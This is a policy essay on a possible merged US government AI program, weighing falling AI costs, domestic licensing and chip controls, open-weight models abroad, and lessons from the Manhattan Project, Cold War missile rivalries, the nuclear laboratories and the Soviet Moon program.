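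### What falling costs change

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score with an AI model falls about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by Epoch AI. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

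At that rate, a task that costs $100 million today would cost about $7.7 million in a year and $590,000 in two years. If the task were to have thousands of AI agents search the world's most common software for security flaws, only a government or a very large company could pay for it now, but a small company or a criminal gang could in two years. The actual costs could differ a good deal, because the price of a new level of performance falls about 75-fold a year at first and only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

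The falling prices are for running a model, and the cost of training one may fall much more slowly. Some of the fall comes from competition, which forces companies to charge less even if their own costs stay the same. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level of performance can briefly charge extra. The end of that extra charge doesn't help a rival that wants to train its own model.

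Developers can also make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train. The computing power needed for training is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens therefore takes as much computing power to train as one with 20 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. The smaller model costs about a fifth as much to run, so if it performs equally well, the price of using AI falls by 80% with no change in the cost of training. Developers of open models have moved in this direction. According to Epoch AI, the training data per parameter in their models has grown about threefold a year since 2022.

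Training gets cheaper over time for a developer that only wants to match an old model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that better methods halve the computing power required about every eight months, while the cost of training a frontier model has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The table applies these rates to a starting cost of $100 million and leaves out any savings from cheaper chips.

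| | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the same task | $100 million | $7.7 million | $0.6 million |
| Training a model as good as today's | $100 million | $35 million | $12.5 million |
| Training a model at the frontier | $100 million | $350 million | $1.2 billion |

Last year's capabilities therefore become more affordable for an outside developer, while frontier capabilities become less so. Open weights reduce the outsider's costs further, because somebody else has already paid for the training and the outsider pays only to run the model.

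Tabarrok (2026) thinks in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat than they look, because the leading companies' models are also getting cheaper to run. That is a good point about companies that sell their models, but it doesn't apply to a merged program that kept its best models secret.

### How the government could close the field at home

The US government could require a license for any training run above a certain size, reserve the newest chips for the merged program and track the rest. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a similar system, meant instead to let governments stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments would ban training above a limit on computing power, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centers and make sure new chips went only to those data centers. They would also restrict research that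 made the limit easier to get around.

Such a system could probably keep American competitors away from the frontier for a while. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and relatively few large data centers hold most of the world's AI computing power. A frontier training run can require 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and that many would be hard to hide in the United States.

The limit would become less effective as training methods improved. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, in two years it would take about 11,000 at the 3-fold rate, which would still need a conspicuous data center, or about 28 at the 60-fold rate, which would fit in a small room. One participant in the discussion of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*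 found a 16- to 26-fold fall reasonable for the cost of reaching benchmark scores, but thought it overstated how quickly training methods improve. Developers might also spread a training run over many small sites, each below the limit.

If licensing stopped American companies from releasing strong open-weight models, American businesses that wanted to run a model on their own computers would have to choose an older one or a foreign one, and the best foreign ones are Chinese.

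### What it could not reach abroad

The United States cannot use licensing to recall a model that people have already downloaded. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and tried to limit its export. Encryption spread anyway through academic publications and open-source software, and the government had largely given up by 2000. But encryption didn't need giant data centers, so the comparison fits copying finished models better than training new ones.

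The government has more influence over developers that still need American chips. It could slow the Gulf programs by withholding chips, and Europe imports its AI chips too. But using this influence could persuade other countries to build alternatives. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, so Europe, though an ally, paid for its own satellite navigation system, Galileo. After Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models in June 2026, France's president warned that European governments could not rely on models that might disappear overnight. A merger that put every leading American model under one government's control would strengthen his argument.

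The supply of open-weight models is not guaranteed either. Beijing could restrict their release, or Chinese companies could decide to stop releasing them. Graylin reports that Alibaba is debating whether to keep giving models away or protect its revenue. If the Chinese companies stopped, many of the smaller outsiders would lose the models they build on.

The June order covered foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic, and Just Security called its breadth unprecedented. A merged program that followed the same rule would exclude some of its own researchers, and developers outside the program would be eager to hire them.

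Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Washington could order Google, its American owner, to put DeepMind's models and chips into the program, but it could not order the London staff to work for the US government. British law also lets ministers block some takeovers of AI companies on national security grounds. If the London researchers did not join, Britain would have one of the strongest AI teams outside the program. But they would lose Google's computing power, and without a rich backer they would be short of chips, as Mistral is.

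### Whether followers would make a merged program hurry

An outsider several months behind would give a merged program little reason to skip safety tests, because it could not overtake the program during a short delay. Even if the program stopped releasing models, followers could keep training on the outputs of older ones and use cheaper methods to approach its level. To overtake it, they would need to do frontier training runs, and most do not have the chips.

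If the merged program paused for a year, a developer six months behind could become a near-equal rival. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a model of AI progress in which a developer with a constant training budget eventually comes close to one whose budget grows exponentially, as long as performance has an upper limit. Benchmarks have such a limit, since no model can score above 100%. The abilities a merged program would care about most, such as doing AI research, may not have one within reach.

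Outsiders could also reduce the program's income. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that models that can run on a home computer trail the frontier by a year or less, so leading companies have to keep improving to keep their customers. A joint venture that depended on sales would have the same problem, but a tax-funded program would not.

The spread of dangerous abilities creates another kind of deadline. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. If a merged program built a model with a new hacking ability and expected an open-weight version in seven months, software makers would have about seven months to prepare. The program would have good reason to share its findings with them quickly. But this deadline would not be a reason to rush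 to an even stronger model, and building one could shorten the next deadline if outsiders learned from it.

Which labs merge matters more than how many developers stay outside, because a near-equal rival could win while the program waited. A merger that left out SpaceXAI would preserve a domestic competitor with access to one of the world's largest data centers. Leaving out Mistral or Thinking Machines would probably make little difference, unless another government or a very rich company gave them the computing power they lack.

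## The Manhattan Project and the reactions of rival states

Advocates of a merged program cite the Manhattan Project more than any other precedent, usually to show what a government can build when it concentrates talent and money. It is also the best-known example of how other states react to such a project. The United States started it because it feared a German bomb, and continued after that fear had ended. Two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, the Soviet Union set up its own crash program.

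### Racing a rival that had stopped

The fear of Germany was reasonable at first. German scientists had split uranium in 1938. According to HistoryNet, Germany began uranium research two years before the United States did, and when the Allies attacked a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a reactor ingredient, Germany quickly rebuilt it. Many people thought Germany might be two years ahead. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that European physicists such as Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi had no evidence to the contrary, so they assumed that Germany's best scientists had all of German industry behind them.

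By the end of 1942, Germany had concluded that an attempt to build a bomb would probably fail. Its scientists continued their research, but it never became an industrial effort on the American scale, according to *The Race for the Bomb*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. In *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), for the same museum, the Stanford historian cites an estimate that the German project employed about 1,000 people. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what he needed, Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded the scientists were not serious.

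Heisenberg later said that the German government had become more interested in nuclear physics because it worried about an American bomb, according to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. That worry did not lead to a crash program, so a state that suspects a rival of building a powerful weapon will not always race to match it.

The Allies took about two years to find out that Germany had given up on building an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent an intelligence team called the Alsos Mission into Europe behind the advancing troops. The team reached Strasbourg in November 1944, eight months before the first American atomic test. The German scientists captured there refused to talk, but they had left their papers behind. Samuel Goudsmit, the team's chief scientist, later called these papers "irrefutable documentary evidence"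 that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind in reactor research, as quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.

The leaders of a merged AI program could make the same mistake about China. If they treated a lack of evidence as a sign of danger, they might rush for years to beat a crash program that did not exist.

### Why the work went on

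Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to the project from Britain, left it on Christmas Eve 1944. According to *Retrospective*, an obituary by Holdren, Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed in building a bomb.

In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat explains that he joined the Manhattan Project to prevent a Nazi victory. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies and losing thousands of soldiers a day. By the end of the year he could see that the war in Europe would be over before the bomb was ready and that the Germans had abandoned their own project, so he no longer had a reason to stay.

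Rotblat's colleagues most often told him they were staying out of curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Some expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

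The security service also made it harder for others to follow his example. It had compiled a file accusing him of spying. Although he could refute much of it, the service's chief at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico, insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. He said instead that he was worried about his wife in Poland. A researcher who leaves an AI company over safety can usually say so in public, but a secret state program could prevent this.

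The hurry to finish the bomb in 1945 was meant to end the war, and was not racing pressure in the strict sense, because Japan was not about to build one. But the project's leaders were already treating the Soviet Union as the next rival. Groves's remark is weak evidence of this by itself, since Rotblat wrote it down some forty years later and did not vouch for the exact words. American actions in 1945 are stronger evidence. Shortly after the fighting in Europe ended, the Alsos team entered a German town the night before Soviet troops were due and took away its radium without telling the Soviets. Holloway adds that American forces removed 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area that was to become part of the Soviet zone, and that Soviet intelligence knew about it.

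### What Moscow knew during the war

Soviet physicists came up with the idea of a bomb independently of the Americans. In 1941 two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, calculated that 10 kilograms of material could sustain an explosive chain reaction. The German invasion that June stopped their work.

In October a Soviet spy in London passed on a British report which concluded that a bomb was possible within a few years. Moscow did nothing about it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who controlled the secret police, suspected that the report was a trap.

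Stalin approved a small project in September 1942. Accounts differ about what persuaded him, and several factors may have contributed. Holloway mentions information about German work, while Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, emphasize intelligence about the British and American efforts. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, Georgy Flerov, a young physicist in the Red Army, also wrote to Stalin that year. He had noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from foreign journals and correctly concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb.

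The Soviet State Defense Committee's 1942 order, *On the Organization of Work on Uranium*, was modest. It required the Academy of Sciences to set up a laboratory and report by April 1943 on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. In 1944 Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, wrote to Beria about the "colossal development" of the work abroad and pleaded for more support. Beria took over the project at the end of that year, but in May 1945 he and Kurchatov asked for only about 400 more people. Holloway estimates that the project then had about 1,000 people, or perhaps fewer.

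By that time Klaus Fuchs, a physicist spying for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, had sent details of the plutonium bomb and of a problem with plutonium that Soviet scientists had not known about. Other agents reported that the Americans would test the bomb on July 10, six days before the actual test. The Soviet leadership therefore knew that the United States was close to success, but still kept its own work at the scale of a laboratory.

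### The crash program

On August 20, 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) created a Special Committee of nine people under Beria to supervise everything from uranium mining to the bomb itself. No other organization could interfere with the work or ask for information about it without special permission. The committee had ten days to recommend which institutes and factories the new program should take over, and Beria was to organize more spying on foreign atomic work.

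In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense on the atomic bomb, although the Soviet Union had just lost 26 or 27 million people in the war. By 1951 the Soviet program involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining uranium or searching for it. Kurchatov and Khariton decided to copy the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to work quickly.

A Soviet government order of June 1946 called for a bomb to be ready for testing by January 1, 1948, according to Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov in *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project*. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb almost 20 months late, on August 29, 1949. Houghton reports that American officials and scientists had nevertheless agreed that the earliest probable date was 1953. American intelligence had correctly judged the German program in 1944 but misjudged the Soviet one by almost four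 years, so a merged AI program could not safely assume that it knew the size of its lead.

The evidence that the Soviet Union hurried is clearer than the evidence of how much safety it gave up. The Soviet weapons laboratory could put up buildings without approved plans or cost estimates, and work on the bomb's design began before its workshops were ready. But Goncharov and colleagues say that the scientists tested their copy of the American bomb only after checking the stolen information with a full set of experiments and calculations. The scientists also had a personal reason to be thorough. A story went around that Beria had listed who would be shot and who would be imprisoned if the test failed. Holloway doubts that the list existed but thinks the story shows how the scientists saw their own position.

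### Whether the project, its secrecy or its use was to blame

The timing suggests that the American use of the bomb sped up the Soviet program more than its development did. After nearly four years of intelligence about Allied work, the Soviet Union had one small project, but two weeks after Hiroshima the bomb was the state's highest priority. *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* argues that Stalin regarded the bombing as a move against the Soviet Union, meant to deny it gains in the Far East and give the Americans the upper hand after the war. Goncharov and colleagues also write that the events of 1945 forced Soviet leaders to take emergency measures.

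Some evidence suggests that the Soviet program would have sped up even without Hiroshima. When Truman told Stalin at Potsdam in July that the United States had an unusually destructive weapon, Stalin said afterward that the Soviet project would have to go faster, according to the memoirs of three Soviet officials who were there. The end of the war with Germany had also freed people and factories. Without Hiroshima, the Soviet Union might have started its crash program some months or years later.

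The secrecy of the Manhattan Project was less effective than its planners intended. It did keep the Germans ignorant. A transcript in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) records that when captured German physicists heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg suggested that some "dilettante in America" had fooled the authorities. But the Soviet Union found out about the project, and the secrecy may have made relations with the Soviets worse. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted to tell Stalin about the bomb before anyone used it, hoping that the United States and the Soviet Union would see it as a common threat and cooperate.

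Holloway agreed with Bohr when he began writing his history of the Soviet bomb, but changed his mind. He now thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans told him, and might have taken openness as a threat. He still believes Truman should have told Stalin plainly about the bomb and the plan to use it, because that might have reduced mistrust. He seems right that openness might have helped relations without doing much to slow the Soviet program, since Stalin's spies had already told him most of what an announcement would have revealed.

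The United States also made little diplomatic use of its lead. Holloway says that between Hiroshima and June 1946, the American and Soviet governments did not discuss what the bomb meant for them, beyond arranging to set up a United Nations commission. Groves instead tried to secure Western control of the world's uranium, and in December 1945 he claimed control of about 90% of the known uranium and thorium. The Soviet Union then found large deposits in its zone of Germany. Advanced AI chips would be harder to replace, because a country cannot find them by prospecting.

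Katzke and Futerman fear that a state facing a rival's long lead might attack. The Soviet Union faced an American nuclear monopoly for four years and responded with spying, a crash program and political defiance instead of a strike on American laboratories. This is only partly reassuring, because Stalin did not expect a war for another 20 or 30 years, and the early bombs were much less decisive than superintelligence might be. A later Russian study found that even the 1,000 or so American bombs of 1953 would not have won a war against the Soviet Union.

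### The hydrogen bomb

A second round began in 1950, when President Truman decided to build a hydrogen bomb five months after the first Soviet atomic test. His scientific advisers had opposed it. A hydrogen bomb uses nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful than the bombs of 1945.

Soviet scientists had been studying the idea of a hydrogen bomb since 1946, partly with information from Fuchs. In the summer of 1949 they advised Beria that it was probably possible and recommended going ahead. Beria was busy with the first atomic test and did nothing at first, but the test cannot fully explain the delay, because he still did nothing for five months after it succeeded.

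Truman's announcement appeared in the newspapers at the start of February. Beria immediately asked for draft orders, and Stalin signed them on about February 24. In a covering letter, Beria wrote that the weapon would be difficult and expensive, but that the Soviet Union needed it because the Americans would have it.

Later Soviet reactions also depended on what Soviet leaders knew about American tests. When the United States tested a hydrogen bomb of about ten megatons in November 1952, they did not know how powerful it was and paid it limited attention. The Soviets detected the large American tests of 1954, which seem to have led them to find a similar design of their own. They tested it in November 1955.

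American restraint in 1950 might not have stopped the Soviets. According to Amok Dispatch's summary of Holloway's book, Holloway doubted that Stalin would have shown similar restraint. The American announcement probably affected when the Soviet program started more than whether it did.

This is a closer parallel to an AI merger than Hiroshima is. Nobody had built the new weapon yet, and the rival already had capable scientists working on it. A public decision by the American government was enough to turn their research into a national program within a month. China's AI companies are in a similar position to those scientists, though the country's leaders could decide they have better uses for their chips.

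### How well the comparison fits

The Manhattan Project shows how other states may respond to a national project. It cannot show what happens when a government ends a race between its own companies, including whether developers become more careful, because no American companies were competing to build a bomb when it began. It also began during a world war, when each side had good reason to assume the worst, and the Soviet Union learned what the bomb could do from the destruction of a city. Chinese leaders can follow American AI through the models that companies release, so they might react more gradually, and a peacetime merger would not have to involve an attack on anyone.

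Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray, and that analysts have paid too little attention to the Manhattan Project comparison. A nuclear weapon does harm directly, while an AI model does harm later, when people misuse it on a large scale. She does find the analogy useful as a warning about giving one person too much responsibility. The American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the heads of AI companies decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. A merged program would concentrate those decisions further. Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI, and a project founded to win a race would be unlikely to provide it.

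The historian Adam Tooze (2026) objects to the comparison on different grounds. In *Against historic normalization*, he argues that private greed and risky finance drive today's AI, and he cites a colleague's remark that stopping the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. A government that took over the labs and paid off their investors could remove some of that financial pressure. But the Manhattan Project had no investors, and it still continued after its leaders knew that Germany was not building a bomb.

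## Rivalry inside state weapons programs

Later weapons programs, unlike the Manhattan Project, can show whether rivalry survives when one government owns every team. In the 1950s and 1960s, the American armed services, two American nuclear laboratories and the Soviet Union's rocket designers competed for work from their own governments. Competition among the Soviet designers probably helped ruin their country's attempt to land people on the Moon.

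### Two missiles for one job

In 1955 the US Army proposed a missile called Jupiter and the Air Force proposed one called Thor. Both missiles would carry a nuclear warhead about 1,500 miles. *The Thor-Jupiter Controversy* (Armacost, 1999) describes how each service wanted responsibility for American missiles of that range. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson let both projects go ahead. The Army developed Jupiter at its Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, at first in partnership with the Navy, while Douglas Aircraft built Thor for the Air Force.

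The chemist George Kistiakowsky, who advised the White House, explained why in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Killian*. Officials had paid for back-up programs because they were not sure that any one missile would work. If two missiles each had an independent 60% chance of being ready on time, the chance of having at least one was 84%. By the time Kistiakowsky wrote, confidence was high that every program would deliver. If each missile's chance had risen to 95%, a second missile would have added less than five percentage points.

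Closing one of the programs proved much harder than starting both. According to Albertson's *1956*, "persistent and intensifying differences" among the services, especially over guided missiles, forced Wilson to divide their roles. His memorandum of November 26, 1956, gave the Air Force control of land-based missiles with Jupiter's range and limited the Army to a range of about 200 miles. The Army could go on developing Jupiter but could not use it. The Navy left the partnership at about the same time to build its own missile.

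The services still did not cooperate. When the Army asked the Air Force what it needed from Jupiter, Air Force officers refused to answer, saying they had no instructions. The services also fought in public. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Missile Hoax*, which took the Air Force's side, accused the Army of presenting routine test launches, and even failed ones, as triumphs.

In August 1957 Wilson ordered a committee of three to merge Thor and Jupiter into one missile, to end what Time called a "bitter and expensive" rivalry. Two of its members were the generals in charge of the competing programs. Their staffs produced thousands of pages comparing the missiles, and the September deadline passed without a decision. The third member, Wilson's assistant William Holaday, then told the National Security Council that it was too early to choose. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik,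 the first satellite, in October, Wilson's successor put both missiles into production.

The government therefore paid for two development teams, two production lines and two series of test flights. This gave it a backup in case one missile failed and two ways of protecting a warhead from the heat of reentry, but it also produced two missiles that did the same job. The backup was probably worth the money in 1955, but much less so once both missiles were likely to work.

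Washington wanted such a missile quickly because the Soviet Union was building missiles too, but the rivalry between the services did not depend on the Soviet threat. When the National Security Council approved the merger in the summer of 1957, the head of the CIA told it that he had no evidence of anything new or dramatic in the Soviet missile program, yet the services were competing fiercely. When the Soviet threat did become dramatic a few months later, it saved the weaker program instead of uniting the two.

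It is less clear that the rivalry made anyone careless. Thor failed repeatedly in tests until Colonel Richard Jacobson took over and introduced strict quality control, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *people create high velocity outcomes*. The Air Force may have flown Thor too early to beat the Army. But its Atlas missile, which had no Army competitor, was also having problems at the time, and the same remedy worked for both.

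The Navy avoided much of this fight by building Polaris, a missile that could be launched from a submerged submarine, which neither of the other services could offer. Many people had thought such a missile was impossible. *The Polaris System Development* (Sapolsky, 1972) counts the program among the most costly and successful the federal government has undertaken, and describes the bureaucratic strategies its supporters used to protect it. There was little competition inside the program. The Atlantic Council notes that the Navy awarded almost all the development contracts without formal bidding, to the only companies it trusted to do the work. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960. A merged AI program would not necessarily need rival teams to move fast.

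### A second nuclear laboratory

Until 1952, Los Alamos designed all American nuclear weapons. The physicist Edward Teller thought the laboratory was neglecting the hydrogen bomb and wanted a second one. The Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw Los Alamos, did not want one, so Teller looked for support elsewhere.

Physics and History's *The Second Weapons Lab* (2020) describes how Edward Teller got a second weapons laboratory. Two advisers to the Air Force arranged for Teller, accompanied by a RAND analyst, to brief the secretary of defense. This led to an invitation to brief a committee of the National Security Council, whose members included Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. A senior defense official told the committee that he was dissatisfied with Los Alamos and wanted a second laboratory, and the secretary of state agreed. Dean gave in, and the laboratory opened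 at Livermore, California, in September 1952.

The University of California ran both Los Alamos and Livermore for the government, so the laboratories competed under the same owner and manager. Livermore's job was to work on designs deliberately different from those at Los Alamos, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). The thinking was partly that talented people do better work when equally talented people challenge them.

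The laboratories competed for warhead assignments from the armed services, their only customers. *Warhead politics*, an MIT thesis on the two-laboratory system, identifies several influences on their behavior, including military demand, support for competition in Congress and an informal rule against duplicating each other's work. The rule gave Livermore, the newer laboratory, a reason to be bold, since it had to offer something Los Alamos was not already doing.

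Livermore and Los Alamos, for example, competed to design the warhead for the Navy's Polaris missile. Teller told the Navy that Livermore could produce a one-megaton warhead weighing only 400 pounds by the time the missile was ready. J. Carson Mark of Los Alamos thought half that yield was achievable, according to Naval Gazing's *NWAS Polaris Part 1*. The Navy realized that either warhead would be powerful enough and went ahead. Livermore, which had promised more, got the assignment in 1957. The first Polaris warheads yielded about 600 kilotons, closer to Mark's estimate than to Teller's.

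Competition encouraged a laboratory to promise too much in this case, but it also gave the Navy a second estimate, so the Navy could check that its plan would work even if Teller was wrong. If only one laboratory had made an estimate, the Navy would have had more trouble judging it.

The United States tested its first large hydrogen device in November 1952, two months after Livermore opened. Los Alamos had done the work, and Livermore can hardly have contributed much, though the threat of a competitor may have spurred Los Alamos on. The dates cast doubt on the view, which Washington Monthly attributes to historians, that the bad feeling between the laboratories was worth it because competition gave the United States the hydrogen bomb sooner.

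Scientists at Los Alamos regarded the new laboratory at Livermore as radical and potentially dangerous, while those at Livermore thought Los Alamos was stodgy. These rivals' opinions are not evidence that Livermore had more accidents. The military service building the missile usually set the timetable for its warhead. The Soviet Union was the reason for the hurry, but a laboratory that missed the date also risked losing the next assignment to its American competitor.

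The benefit to safety is easier to see today, because the United States no longer tests nuclear weapons and Los Alamos and Livermore rely on each other to check their work. Los Alamos quotes a Livermore colleague who says that this review has become even more important without tests. Both laboratories have an interest in saying so, because it justifies keeping both open. Still, few people outside them would know enough to find a mistake in a warhead design. A merged AI program that kept its models secret would have the same shortage of qualified critics.

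### The Soviet chief designers

The Soviet Union developed its rockets in design bureaus, state organizations each led by a chief designer. Sergei Korolev's bureau built the rocket that launched Sputnik. Valentin Glushko's bureau made most of the large engines. Mikhail Yangel and Vladimir Chelomei ran competing bureaus that built missiles and also sought a share of space exploration.

These bureaus had no private owners, but in *Fighting Each Other*, Siddiqi (2014) finds that they competed in something close to a market. Each needed large, continuing contracts to survive. When the military wanted a new weapon, several bureaus submitted proposals that exaggerated what their designs could do and how soon they would be ready. Political connections also helped. Yangel's bureau was in Dnepropetrovsk, where the future Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had been a party secretary, and Korolev could telephone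 Nikita Khrushchev directly.

The officials who oversaw military industry knew little about space technology and were afraid of offending the designers' patrons, so they often approved several projects for the same purpose. In the late 1960s Yangel and Chelomei fought so hard over the next generation of intercontinental missiles that the episode became known as the "little civil war". Brezhnev couldn't choose between their missiles and paid for both, which wasted billions of rubles.

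Soviet weapons designers used the American threat against each other, although in some models an outside rival reduces conflict within a group. Each designer claimed that the United States was ahead in his own field and that only his project could catch up. Officials had trouble checking these claims because they could not easily tell real American programs from speculation by American journalists.

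### The R-16 disaster

On October 24, 1960, Yangel's first intercontinental missile, the R-16, exploded on its launch pad in Kazakhstan. Yangel was competing with Korolev to supply the Soviet Union's next missiles. Korolev's R-7 could take 20 hours to prepare for launch. The R-16's propellants stayed liquid at ordinary temperatures, so crews could keep it ready. But they were highly toxic and ignited on contact with each other.

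According to Air & Space's *The Nedelin Disaster*, work on the missile was ahead of schedule for a first launch in July 1961. Then Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, decided to launch by November 7, 1960, the anniversary of the Russian Revolution, and exhausted workers began to take shortcuts.

*Challenge to Apollo*, Siddiqi's NASA history of the Soviet space program, describes what followed. A propellant leak on October 23 delayed the launch by a day. The commission in charge, which Nedelin chaired, ordered repairs while the missile was still full of fuel. Half an hour before the planned launch, about 200 people were near the pad, including Nedelin, who scoffed when someone suggested he leave. The engine of the missile's second stage then fired by mistake and set off the propellants in the stage below. The control system had no circuit to block the false command.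 Yangel survived because he had gone into a bunker to smoke.

*Challenge to Apollo* puts the number of dead at 126 and notes that other reports range from 92 to 165, while The Space Review gives a range of 60 to 150. The government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash. Soviet readers learned the truth from a magazine in 1989, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster*.

The November 7 deadline came from inside the Soviet state, since nothing the Americans were doing required a launch by then. American competition still mattered, because the R-16 was meant to counter the American Atlas, and Khrushchev had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Competition with Korolev may have made Yangel's bureau more willing to accept the new date, but the decisive pressure seems to have come from Nedelin, who set the deadline and also led the commission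 that could have ordered everyone away from the pad.

### A divided Moon program

President Kennedy announced in 1961 that the United States would land people on the Moon. The Soviet government took more than three years to respond, partly because its designers were fighting over money and who should do the work.

Korolev wanted to go to the Moon with a giant rocket called the N1, which had little support from the military. In May 1964 he drafted a letter to Brezhnev complaining that the Defense Ministry had cut that year's money for the launch site from 11 million rubles to 4 million, and warning that the Americans might land as early as 1967. *Challenge to Apollo* argues that Korolev wanted both to compete with Apollo, the American Moon program, and to save the N1 from cancellation by giving it a purpose. Siddiqi (2004), in *Soviet Decision to go to the Moon*, also sees Apollo's influence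 in Korolev making a Moon landing his top priority.

The government divided the work that summer. In June it canceled a large rocket that Yangel had proposed for the Moon. On August 3 it gave Korolev the landing and Chelomei a separate project to fly one cosmonaut around the Moon. Korolev's bureau had already spent at least two years on its own spacecraft for such a flight. The government wanted the flight by early 1967 and the landing in 1967 or 1968, to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the revolution. The anniversary mattered more to Soviet leaders than Kennedy's deadline of 1969.

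By August 1965 Chelomei was far behind. Inspectors who visited his bureau that September saw wooden models of his spacecraft, and the next day Korolev's engineers showed them at least ten metal models of theirs. Korolev had argued for a single program for both flying around the Moon and landing on it. According to NASA's history, the government instead told him to build the spacecraft for the flight around the Moon and Chelomei to build its rocket, while the landing remained a separate project with a different rocket. Korolev then chose a heavier guidance system from an old ally, although his own engineers warned that it would delay them by two or three years.

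Korolev also risked cosmonauts' lives to stay ahead of the Americans. In 1964 his bureau rebuilt a one-man capsule to carry three. The men would have no spacesuits or ejection seats, and the rocket meant to pull them clear of an exploding launcher was not ready, so nobody could have saved them during about the first half minute of the flight. Some of his engineers objected that this was unsafe and wanted to wait for a better spacecraft, but Korolev won them over by promising one of the seats to an engineer from the bureau. The three men returned safely that October. Most of the pressure to take these risks came from the foreign rival.

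### The N1's engines

Glushko was the obvious person to build the N1's engines, but he and Korolev disagreed about the propellants. Korolev wanted liquid oxygen and kerosene, which could lift more, though the oxygen had to be kept very cold. Glushko wanted nitrogen tetroxide and UDMH, a toxic fuel. The military preferred propellants like these for its missiles, so Glushko could have sold it the same engines.

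In July 1962 a commission under the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh spent two weeks reviewing the N1's design. The rivals had given very different prices per ton for each propellant.

| | Glushko's figure | Korolev's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen tetroxide | 55 | 181 |
| UDMH | 1,800 | 2,143 |
| Liquid oxygen | 41 | 110 |
| Kerosene | 39 | 80 |

Korolev's figures included some overhead costs. Glushko left out the cost of keeping oxygen cold, but argued that this cost made oxygen several times more expensive than it looked. Each man also cited American practice that supported his own choice of propellant. Glushko pointed out that American missiles were switching to propellants like his, while Korolev maintained that 95% of American work on rocket engines used liquid oxygen.

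They also argued about safety. Korolev pointed out that Glushko's propellants were poisonous. Glushko replied that nobody had been poisoned where crews followed the rules, though the R-16's toxic propellants had killed many people less than two years earlier. He also warned that large oxygen engines tended to burn unevenly and could explode. Each man had a strong reason to look for weaknesses in the other's design, so the commission heard about dangers that the designer himself might not have mentioned.

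The commission voted unanimously for Korolev's propellants, but Glushko refused to build the engines. Khrushchev led the one-party state that employed both men, yet he could not get them to work together, even after inviting them and their wives to his country house to make peace.

The job went to Nikolai Kuznetsov, who designed aircraft engines and had never flown a rocket engine. Most of the test facilities were busy with Glushko's military engines, so Kuznetsov got too little equipment, and got it late. The program also decided not to build a stand for testing the whole first stage, with its 30 engines, on the ground. Glushko kept trying to replace the N1. In the mid-1960s he and Chelomei proposed another Moon rocket. The government funded it while more than 500 organizations were already working on the N1, then dropped it in 1968.

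The N1 first flew on February 21, 1969. The commander of the launch site had refused to approve the launch because of defects in the rocket and ground equipment, but backed down under pressure from ministers and designers. A fire broke out among the engines, and the control system shut them all down after about 70 seconds. Dmitry Ustinov, the party official in charge of the space program, wanted the second rocket ready sooner, and engineers had no time to make many of the changes they had planned after the first failure. That rocket fell back onto its pad on July 3, less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed on the Moon. By some estimates the explosion was as powerful as 250 tons of TNT. Nobody died, because the crews had left the area. Launches in 1971 and 1972 also failed, and the government suspended the program in 1974.

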